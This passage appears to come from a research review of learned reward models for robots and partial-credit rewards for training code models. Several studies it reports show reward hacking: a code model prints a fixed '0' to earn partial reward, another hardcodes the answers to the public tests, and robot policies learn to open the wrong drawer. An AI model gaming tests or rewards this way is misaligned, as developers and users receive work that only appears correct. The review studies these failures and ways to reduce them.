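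The full benchmark has 2,831 attempts, and a person checked every label. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, but it was also used in creating and checking the labels, which may have lowered its error. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, had an error of 0.906. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

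Average error is also an imprecise measure for pass-or-fail tasks. Scoring a 4 as a 5 counts the same as scoring a 1 as a 2, but only the first mistake makes a failure look like a success.

### Is progress easier to learn than success?

Before choosing the five-point scale, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of learned reward in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks. They used three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. The simulator labelled videos of complete attempts in three ways:

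- success or failure, as 1 or 0;
- progress as any number from 0 to 1;
- progress in five levels.

They trained a vision-language model on each kind of label, then used each model's scores as the reward for improving a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. For comparison, they also trained policies using the simulator's true pass-or-fail result as the reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds and measured true success throughout.

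Both learned progress rewards worked nearly as well as the true verdict, with little difference between continuous scores and five levels. The learned pass-or-fail reward did significantly worse.

The true verdict is also a pass-or-fail reward and it worked well, so the problem was learning the verdict from video rather than using a pass-or-fail reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn, possibly because a small mistake in a progress score changes the reward only slightly, while a wrong verdict switches it between 0 and 1. The policies had first learned from demonstrations, so they probably succeeded often enough to learn from the true verdict. The result may not hold for tasks where success is very rare.

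In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tested versions of the five-level reward model saved at several points in its training, plus the original model before any training on these labels. They measured each version's error on new videos, then used that version to train policies on all three tasks. Versions with lower error tended to produce more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports testing reward models on recorded attempts before using them. But the versions all came from one model, and including the untrained one may have strengthened the correlation. The experiment also doesn't show that two different models with the same average error would train equally good policies, especially if one makes more of its mistakes on near-misses.

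The team also compared learned rewards with human ones on a real robot arm. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models gave scores from 1 to 5. The success rates, from 20 trials each, were:

| Reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

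RoboReward closed much of the gap to human rewards. The remaining difference is two trials out of 20 on the drawer task, too few to show that human rewards were better, and five on the monkey task. Gemini Robotics-ER gave the maximum score to one attempt in which the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

### Prompted models and progress between moments

Some developers prompt a general-purpose model instead of training one. GVL (Generative Value Learning) gives the model a video's frames in random order and prompts it to score how far the task has progressed in each one. Because the frames are shuffled, the model can't just give each frame a higher score than the last. GVL then puts the scores back in chronological order.

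GVL uses no labels from robot attempts, so what it can recognise in a near-miss depends on the model's general knowledge. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating scores from prompted models as calibrated measures of progress. When Liang and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5 mini, its ranking score on real robots was 0.19, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

Tan and colleagues' Robo-Dopamine predicts how far a robot has moved towards or away from its goal between two moments. It does this by comparing views from several cameras with an image of the completed task. Adding up these changes, called hops, gives a progress score.

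Hop labels can teach a model to recognise when a robot has stopped getting closer to the goal or started to undo its work. The goal image shows exactly what a completed task should look like. But Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can build up when a model adds many small estimates. In a peg task, the last millimetre may change the image very little, so the accumulated error could be larger than the difference between a near-miss and a success.

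### Labelling what went wrong

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed labels. It contains 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks, of which about 70% failed. For 29,500 attempts, it labels each failure by type (36 types), by the requirement left unmet (15 kinds), and by whether the robot recovered. A language model produced the first version of these labels, which agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

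Progress here depends on completed steps, not time. Each task has several phases, and the progress score is the share of steps completed in each phase, averaged across phases. If a peg task had an alignment phase and an insertion phase, a robot that finished the first and half of the second would score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If a later mistake undoes a step, the score falls. The simulator's final pass-or-fail result is a separate label, so a near-miss can have high progress and still count as a failure. The failure labels include the reason, such as a lost grip or a missed position.

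Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all of these labels. Its reward at each check is

change in progress − penalty for failure type,

and at the end of the attempt it adds the predicted success score and subtracts a penalty for unmet requirements. This reward does not cancel the final progress score, as potential-based shaping would, so a near-miss keeps its partial credit, though the penalties can reduce it.

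The team tested this reward on five simulated tasks, with 100 test scenes per task. The starting policy succeeded 38.0% of the time on average. Training on the simulator's verdict raised this to 40.8%, and training on learned progress and success scores raised it to 40.0%. Training on the learned reward with failure penalties raised it to 50.6%, although two of the five tasks accounted for most of the gain. The two learned rewards came from separately trained models, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. As in Robomimic, learned progress did about as well as the true verdict, but here neither improved the policy much.

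## Do robot reward models score near-misses as successes?

Robot reward models often score near-misses as successes. They catch many failures where an object clearly ends up in the wrong place, but they do little better than guessing when success depends on whether two parts have fully joined. Some also give nearly full credit for performing the right action on the wrong object. A policy trained on such scores can keep increasing its reward without ever completing the task.

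### Agreement with human judges

RoboArena, the collection that supplied RoboReward's natural failures, also includes human scores. An evaluator writes an instruction, several policies try it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used these scores to check three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL running on GPT-5. They took pairs of attempts at the same task with different human scores and added up each model's rewards over each video. They then calculated the fraction of pairs in which the model and the evaluator ranked the same attempt higher, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

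Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects, and 0.52 to 0.62 for tasks that use tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

Low agreement can mean that a model scores the worse attempt too high or the better attempt too low. Two videos show models scoring failed attempts too high. In one, a robot has to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate and spills some outside it. The rewards from ReWiND and GVL keep rising through the spill. In the other, which the team filmed on its own robot, two hands have to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the rewards from all three models keep rising.

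In both videos, nearly everything the robot does matches a successful attempt. The failure is brief, and a model that mainly tracks movement towards the goal can miss it. The videos illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

### Verdicts on 2,197 attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured errors on a much wider set of robots and tasks. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In most of the others, someone staged the mistake or altered a recording of a success.

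They gave 13 vision-language models the instruction and a recording of each attempt, and asked whether it had succeeded. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Model | Type | Average over sources | Contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
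| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Reward model | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |
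| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The averages cover 13 sources, because the remaining one contains only failures. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong about roughly one attempt in four. The test didn't include any GPT-6 model, so newer systems may do better.

The benchmark also leaves out some borderline attempts. Three sources had a middle category, such as RoboReward's grade of 4 for a result that misses one minor requirement, and Navasardyan and colleagues dropped these attempts as ambiguous. Including them would probably have lowered the scores.

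### Why contact is harder to see than motion

The assembly results come from 124 recordings of a person steering a robot arm to put together and take apart components on a standard task board. The 13 models averaged 0.52. The best scored 0.60, which is only modest evidence of skill with so few recordings. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on data from robots moving items from one bin to another.

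Moving an item between bins changes much of the image over many frames, while pushing a peg down the last millimetre changes very little of it, and the gripper may block the view. Navasardyan and colleagues estimate that, in a shot of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels show whether a peg is seated or whether the gripper has closed on something.

Force readings can make the difference obvious. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes the force on a plug as a robot inserts it into a socket:

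1. As the plug approaches, the force is zero.
2. When the plug touches the socket and searches for the opening, the force rises.
3. As the plug slides in, the force drops back to about zero.
4. When the plug reaches the end, the force rises sharply.

If the robot stops too early, the final rise in force doesn't occur. If the plug presses against the rim, the force builds up and then levels off. A reward model that receives only the camera image has neither signal.

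Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models are too generous because they lack information, rather than training data. They reply that people judged the same attempts accurately without feeling any forces. This is a good answer for spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but a weaker one for a plug that is a millimetre short, which a person watching the video might also misjudge. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested the models on images alone, so it is still unknown how much these signals would help.

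The conclusion about contact also rests partly on informal evidence. The researchers read a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure. The assembly source is also difficult for reasons other than contact, because it has small parts and a board that the models may not know.

A reward model could at least flag when it lacks the view needed to judge a task, but none of the 27 reward models and other evaluators tested in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did so. The researchers used 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras. They labelled whether each view showed enough to judge the task, then compared the evaluators' outputs with and without the decisive view.

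### Leaning towards success

When the evidence is unclear, some models default to labeling the attempt a success. Navasardyan and colleagues found this pattern in the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B. In one failed attempt, the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and the model labeled the attempt a success. It did the same when the robot carried a bolt to the hole but turned it only halfway.

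Sometimes the model's reasoning contradicted the images. In one attempt, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple didn't appear in any later frame, but the model described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, some grapes looked like they were in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model answered "success" despite having all three views. More reasoning didn't prevent these mistakes. The model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

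The source with only failures, 30 recordings of staged failures in household kitchen tasks, gives a rough measure of the problem in other models. Gemma-4-31B detected 73% of them, GPT-4o 53%, Gemini 3 Flash 40%, Guardian 30% and RoboReward-8B none. Gemini 3 Flash detected 57% in a repeat run, so these rates are imprecise.

Not every model has this bias. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B labeled almost everything a failure. On recordings from RoboFAC's own source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its reported accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a model that always output "failure" would have done almost as well. RoboReward-8B's errors overlapped most with those of these two models, which suggests that it also often labeled successes as failures outside the staged kitchen tasks.

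### Why RoboReward leads one benchmark and trails on another

RoboReward-8B had the lowest error of the 22 models on its own benchmark, yet on FailBench it trailed five of the six general models by at least three points and Gemini 3 Flash by 15. This may be because artificial failures leave recognisable traces. RoboReward learned largely from successful videos that its developers had cut short or paired with a different instruction. A shortened video may stop mid-movement, and a model could learn to spot the odd ending instead of judging the task. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can raise scores on tests that use the same kind of failure.

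If this explains the conflict, RoboReward should beat its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on failures made in the same way. It did on its own benchmark. Lee and colleagues report that training cut the average error from 0.892 to 0.665 overall, but only from 0.847 to 0.768 on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. The model may have improved more on artificial failures because it learned their traces, although it could also have learned how the benchmark assigns grades.

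FailBench doesn't support the explanation. It includes 100 recordings from RoboReward's benchmark, half graded 5 and half graded 2 or 3. On these, RoboReward-8B and its starting model both scored 0.71, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.86. RoboReward-8B therefore had no advantage over its starting model in judging pass or fail, even on recordings from its own benchmark.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. Average error combines all scoring mistakes, including those that make a failure look like a success, so a model can have a low average error and still be poor at telling success from failure.

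Guardian's results fit the trace explanation somewhat better. On a set of altered recordings from its own developers, Guardian scored 0.85, compared with 0.56 for its starting model. But it also scored higher, 0.74 to 0.58, on another of the developers' sets, which used unaltered videos and failures from a real policy. Familiarity with the developers' data could explain both gains. Across the other 11 sources, Guardian scored 0.60 and its starting model 0.64.

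On FailBench, all five specialised models scored lower on average than the models they were trained from, although two of the gaps were less than half a percentage point. The better-supported explanation is that specialised training did not carry over to new data and sometimes weakened the model's general ability, though traces may also have inflated some scores on home benchmarks.

### Do scores fall when the robot makes a mistake?

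A near-miss can begin with real progress that the robot then loses, so a score during the attempt should be able to go down. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared videos where the robot kept its progress with ones where it later lost it, and movements that had the intended effect with similar ones that did not. The best models' final scores were accurate enough to choose between whole attempts, but scores during an attempt tracked the time elapsed in the video more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

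In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues recorded 3,156 attempts at two tasks for a benchmark: turning parcels so that their labels show, and scanning medicine bottles and putting them away. They marked the frames where the robot dropped something or closed its gripper on nothing. The correct progress score falls during these frames and rises again afterwards.

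The team also trained a model called REMORA to handle moments that could belong to two stages of the task. REMORA uses the likely progress value closest to its previous estimate, whereas Robometer averages the likely values. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 0.033, compared with 0.060 when the team took the median of the same predictions. SARM, an earlier model that also tracks task stages, had a similar error of 0.035 and was slightly better at putting moments in the right order.

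Every attempt in this benchmark eventually succeeds, so it tests whether scores respond to setbacks, but not whether models score a final near-miss as a success. Mistakes are also rare in its test data, occurring in 25 of the 120 bottle attempts and one of the 196 parcel attempts.

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced mix of successful, flawed, failed and unfinished attempts, and included a newer general model, GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own 27-billion-parameter model, which matches the current image against key moments from one successful demonstration, agreed with the correct progress labels better than GPT-6 Astra did. Training it on labels based on the actual state of the task, instead of the usual labels that treat elapsed time as progress, halved the error per frame. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra covers progress overall, so it doesn't establish how well that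 model judges contact.

### How false successes ruin training

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to fit a nut over a peg. The reward was 1 if an ordinary vision-language model classified the attempt as complete and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often classified an attempt as complete when the arm had only picked up the nut.

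Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. A person or program records a few successful demonstrations, three per task in the simulated tests.
2. The method makes clips that all start at the beginning of a demonstration but end at different moments, and labels each clip as complete or incomplete.
3. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong verdicts and proposes a clearer instruction.
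4. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it improves this score:

   share of incomplete clips rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips accepted

5. After 100 rounds, the policy starts training with the best instruction.

With the weight of 0.01, false successes lower the score far more than false failures do. Accepting every complete clip adds only 0.01, the same as rejecting one more incomplete clip in every hundred. An instruction that always leads to "no" would therefore score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid settling on such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times per task in simulation and kept the best result.

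For a task where the robot moves a can, the search cut false successes from 26.1% of incomplete clips to zero, but it also cut the share of complete clips that the model accepted from 100% to 68.8%. This trade makes sense when success is rare. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 10 of them successful, and the same error rates apply. With the original instruction, the model rewards all 10 successes but also about 258 failures, so 96% of the rewards go to failures. With the new instruction, it rewards about seven successes and no failures.

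The better instructions often describe something visible, such as a mug being fully under a coffee machine. Some work even though they are wrong about the scene, including one that describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it that way.

In simulation, the new instructions raised policies' success rates by up to 40%, and results on one task came close to those with true rewards. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its policy did about as well as one trained on a hand-defined success test. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

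The zero rate of false successes comes from the same clips that guided the search, so the rate could be higher on new videos. Every incomplete clip comes from a demonstration that went on to succeed, so the search used no examples of jammed or dropped parts. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instructions could fail if the lighting or camera view changes.

### The right action on the wrong object

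Training on a learned reward can also increase one kind of failure while the true success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success probability as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained on the simulator's own measure of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

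Robometer looked reliable before training. Its AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.85. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and against these the AUC was only 0.54. Against the rest it must have been about 0.91, since

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both well above the 0.32 average for all attempts, and training made both more common. With RoboReward-8B, both averaged 0.95, and both again became more common with training.

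The problem carried over to a real robot. The policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of trials before training on Robometer's scores in simulation, and in 24.2% after. Policies trained on the true measure failed this way in 10.0% of trials.

This may seem to conflict with FailBench, where Navasardyan and colleagues found that models mostly noticed when a robot handled the wrong object. Their finding comes from an informal reading of errors made mainly by Gemma-4-31B. Robometer is much smaller, and two similar drawers that differ only in position may be harder to tell apart than objects of different kinds or colours.

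### Other ways to reduce false successes

Showing a reward model examples of real failures can help. Tian and colleagues added three kinds of information about failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common mistakes made little difference. Adding images from videos of real failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on the hardest tasks. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved, by about 10%, only when the prompt also included an example of how the reward should change over time in a failed attempt.

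To produce these reward examples, the team had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on tasks without collected failures.

In *DenseReward* (2026), adding generated failures to the training data reduced a reward model's average error in estimating progress from 0.131 to 0.081.

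Cropping the image to the area that matters is another option and requires no training. Navasardyan and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a box around the area that would decide the outcome. The same model then judged the attempt from the cropped video. Its average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest, at 10.7 percentage points, on simulated scenes where the important object was small. On contact-heavy assembly, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, so a closer view doesn't solve the contact problem. Neither does a majority vote of the three best models, which scored 0.55 on assembly.

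In simulation, developers can remove the reward for handling the wrong object. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. A wrongly opened drawer now appeared in its original position, and the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

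The difference was greater on a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. In one arrangement of the cubes, training on Robometer's original scores raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. Training on the new scores reduced that rate to zero and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%.

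## Does credit for passing some tests help a model pass them all?

Coding tasks allow partial credit without a learned reward model, because a program that fails overall often passes some of its tests. A developer can use either the test pass rate as the reward or the *binary reward*, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Rewarding a model for the fraction of tests it passes gives a more detailed training signal than a pass-or-fail reward, but this alone has not reliably produced models that solve more problems. Modified forms of test credit have done better.

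### Small rewards can have large effects

A cautious developer might keep partial credit tiny, so that it could never compete with a full pass. In group-relative training this doesn't work, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are two groups of four attempts:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
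| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same number also multiplies the standard deviation by that number, so the two cancel and the advantages stay the same. A program that passes one test in 100 is therefore reinforced as strongly as a complete solution.

Small partial credit has little effect if another attempt in the group passes. With rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 1, the attempt with 0.01 gets an advantage of −0.56, almost the same as the −0.59 for the attempts with 0. But developers add partial credit mainly for groups where no attempt passes, and in those groups the size of the credit makes no difference.

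Another algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide. With RLOO, the best attempt in the first group would get an advantage of 0.01, and the best in the second group 1.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in Lua, a less common language. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing every test. In two runs, a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error earned 0.2.

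The average partial reward rose faster than the reward for full solutions. Many of the programs just printed a fixed string, such as "0", instead of solving the problem, and this was often labeled a "draft" answer in the model's output. On 105 held-out problems from the training source, these two models solved 13.3% and 15.6% on the first attempt, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on the binary reward.

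On a separate benchmark, the gap was less clear. The models with partial credit scored 18.6% and 20.2%, and the one without it scored 23.0%, but two other binary-reward runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. All of these scores are well above the model's 11% before training, so the models with partial credit still learned, but more slowly.

The team also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which the model can read in the problem description. The model learned to write the expected answers to those tests directly into its programs.

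They ended up using the binary reward alone, even for Fortran, where only 0.09% of the untrained model's attempts passed. If those passes were spread evenly, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts would contain none. Training still raised the model's score on the separate benchmark from 0% to 15%. The team had added some advice about Fortran to the training prompts, which may have helped the model find its first solutions. A low average success rate therefore doesn't always make partial credit necessary, especially if a few problems are easy enough for the model to start with.

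### A controlled comparison

A model can exploit a reward for running without errors by writing a program that only prints "0". The test pass rate is harder to exploit because a program has to give correct answers to earn it. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the pass-rate reward with the binary reward while keeping everything else the same.

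They trained three language models on 3,521 programming problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. The models made 16 attempts per problem, and each of the 768 updates used 64 problems. They trained all three models with GRPO, and one also with RLOO. The table shows results on 403 new problems. *Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt passes every test, and *pass@16* is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

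| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward did not consistently improve results. Its pass@1 results ranged from 2.2 points behind to 0.3 points ahead. It was behind on pass@16 in all four comparisons, but only by about seven to nine problems out of 403, so this is weak evidence of harm.

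Partial credit did speed up early learning for the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, but the model trained with the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger lead with GRPO may come from its division by the standard deviation, which amplifies partial credit when full passes are rare.

The two rewards also led to nearly the same set of solved problems. After GRPO training, the two versions of the DeepSeek model agreed on 97% of the training problems, with both solving 2,650 and neither solving 774. If partial credit helped the model solve problems that were too hard to learn with the binary reward, the pass-rate version should have solved many that the binary version couldn't.

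Li and colleagues ruled out the possible explanation that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would make the two rewards almost identical. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the attempts in these groups passed some tests but not all.

They also tried two modified rewards on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave more weight to harder tests and reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%. Neither clearly beat the binary reward throughout.

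### Where the updates point

To find out why the extra information didn't help, Li and colleagues examined single updates on 392 problems. They took a model from early in pass-rate training and chose problems where none of its 16 attempts passed. For each problem, a stronger model had also supplied a correct solution. They then measured the effect of one update as follows:

1. Calculate the 16 advantages from the test pass rates.
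2. Make one small GRPO-style update.
3. Compare the log-probability of the correct solution before and after the update.

If π is the model before the update, π′ is the model after it, and y* is the correct solution to problem x, the change is

Δ = log π′(y* | x) − log π(y* | x).

A positive Δ means the model has become more likely to write that solution. With the binary reward, Δ is exactly zero because all 16 attempts score 0. With the pass-rate reward, Δ was close to zero on most problems. When the team added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, Δ rose noticeably with either reward.

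That last comparison isn't quite fair, since training on a rewritten solution should make the original more likely. An update could also make a different correct solution more likely without changing Δ much. But the near-zero result fits the training runs, where partial credit brought no lasting gain.

For 20 of the problems, Li and colleagues next updated the model on one attempt at a time. In many groups, some attempts made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects partly cancelled when combined.

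In one example, the program receives a grid of integers and has to replace each number with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and then divided by each number in turn. This brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt used a more promising method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward was therefore higher for the brute-force program, although making it fast enough would require a different method.

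To see how common this was, the team had an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, compare every failed attempt with the correct solution. They counted an attempt as fixable if it was close to the correct solution and needed only small changes. They counted it as unproductive if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that suited the tests, or was too slow.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both fixable and unproductive attempts. In 36.5% of these, the best unproductive attempt passed more tests than the best fixable one, so the pass rate was often misleading. In the other 63.5%, the best fixable attempt passed at least as many tests.

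In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one unproductive attempt had a positive advantage while at least one fixable attempt had a negative one. Training would then reinforce the unproductive attempt and penalise the fixable one. A problem counts even if only one such pair occurs among its 16 attempts, so this figure doesn't measure how strong the conflict was.

The rate of conflict also depends heavily on the judge. The original prompt told the judge how many tests each attempt had passed, and removing this information lowered the rate from 57.4% to 41.9%. Across all the prompts and both judges tested, the rate ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%, with every GPT-5.4 result below 27%. The 36.5% figure was more stable, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%. The judges always compared attempts with a single correct solution, so they could count a sound but different approach as unproductive.

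### Many easy tests, few hard ones

Another explanation, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary*, is that most tests are easy, so the pass rate mainly measures success on easy tests. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on TACO, a collection of competition problems, before any reinforcement learning. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that over 80% of the model's attempts passed each one.

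We can see the effect by giving each test j a weight wⱼ. Let pᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt i passes test j and 0 otherwise. The attempt's reward is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ.

Averaging over the M attempts in the group gives

mean reward = (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ ρⱼ,

where ρⱼ is the fraction of attempts that pass test j. Suppose there are 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones with ρ = 0.2, all with a weight of 1. The easy tests contribute 95 to the mean and the hard ones only 2. An attempt can make progress on the hard tests and still fall below average because it missed a few easy ones.

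A large share of the mean isn't enough to cause this problem, though. Subtracting the mean reward from an attempt's reward gives

rᵢ − mean reward = Σⱼ wⱼ (pᵢⱼ − ρⱼ).

The distortion comes from tests that most attempts pass but some fail, especially when a single bug makes a program fail dozens of these tests at once. A test that every attempt passes has p = ρ = 1 and drops out.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, corrects for both the difficulty of each test and the number of similar tests. It first estimates how many tests have a pass fraction close to that of test j:

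N(ρⱼ) = Σₖ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² / 2σ²).

A test with nearly the same pass fraction adds about 1 to this sum, and one with a very different fraction adds almost nothing. The setting σ controls how close two fractions must be to count as similar. The weight of test j is then

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ),

with α = 2 and a very small δ to prevent division by zero. The top of the fraction gives harder tests more weight, and the bottom makes similar tests share their weight.

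Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the 110 tests above. Attempt A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Attempt B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones.

| How tests count | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 90 | 55 |
| More if they are harder | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| More if they are harder, shared among similar tests | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Giving harder tests more weight isn't enough to put B ahead, because there are so many easy tests. Sharing the weight does put B ahead. That B is closer to a full solution is an assumption, though, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other attempt passes.

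VeRPO also calculates one advantage from the pass-or-fail verdict and another from the weighted tests, then adds the two. If the pass rate is the only reward, fixing the last failed test in a near-miss that passes 49 out of 50 adds just 0.02, but including the verdict raises that to about 1.

### How much VeRPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 7,400 TACO problems, with ten attempts per problem. When the model had one try at each problem, VeRPO's average pass@1 across six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than GRPO's with the binary reward. When the model could revise its program up to three times after seeing test results, the average gain was 3.12 points, and the gain on problems from the contest site Codeforces was 8.83. A smaller model gained 3.53 points on average.

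With the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups in the multi-try runs typically gave no training signal. With VeRPO, the share was below 25% for most of training.

The team also trained versions with parts of the method removed or replaced. These are the multi-try pass@1 results on two of the benchmarks:

| Training signal | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, standard GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
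| Verdict only, VeRPO's other settings | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Pass rate only | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.28% | 35.23% |
| VeRPO weights only | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| Verdict and pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Verdict and difficulty weights | 30.57% | 35.11% |
| Verdict and VeRPO weights | 33.07% | 40.44% |

About three of the 8.83 points on Codeforces came from changes unrelated to test credit. VeRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it gives slightly less reward for solutions that take more tries. The weighted test credit accounts for the other 5.76 points.

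The plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward when used alone, as Li and colleagues also found. Adding it to the pass-or-fail verdict raised scores by about one point on both benchmarks. Weighting tests by difficulty added nothing worthwhile to the verdict unless similar tests also shared their weight.

### Why reweighting worked in one study and not the other

Li and colleagues also gave harder tests more weight and saw no benefit. Their method differed from VeRPO in three ways that could explain this.

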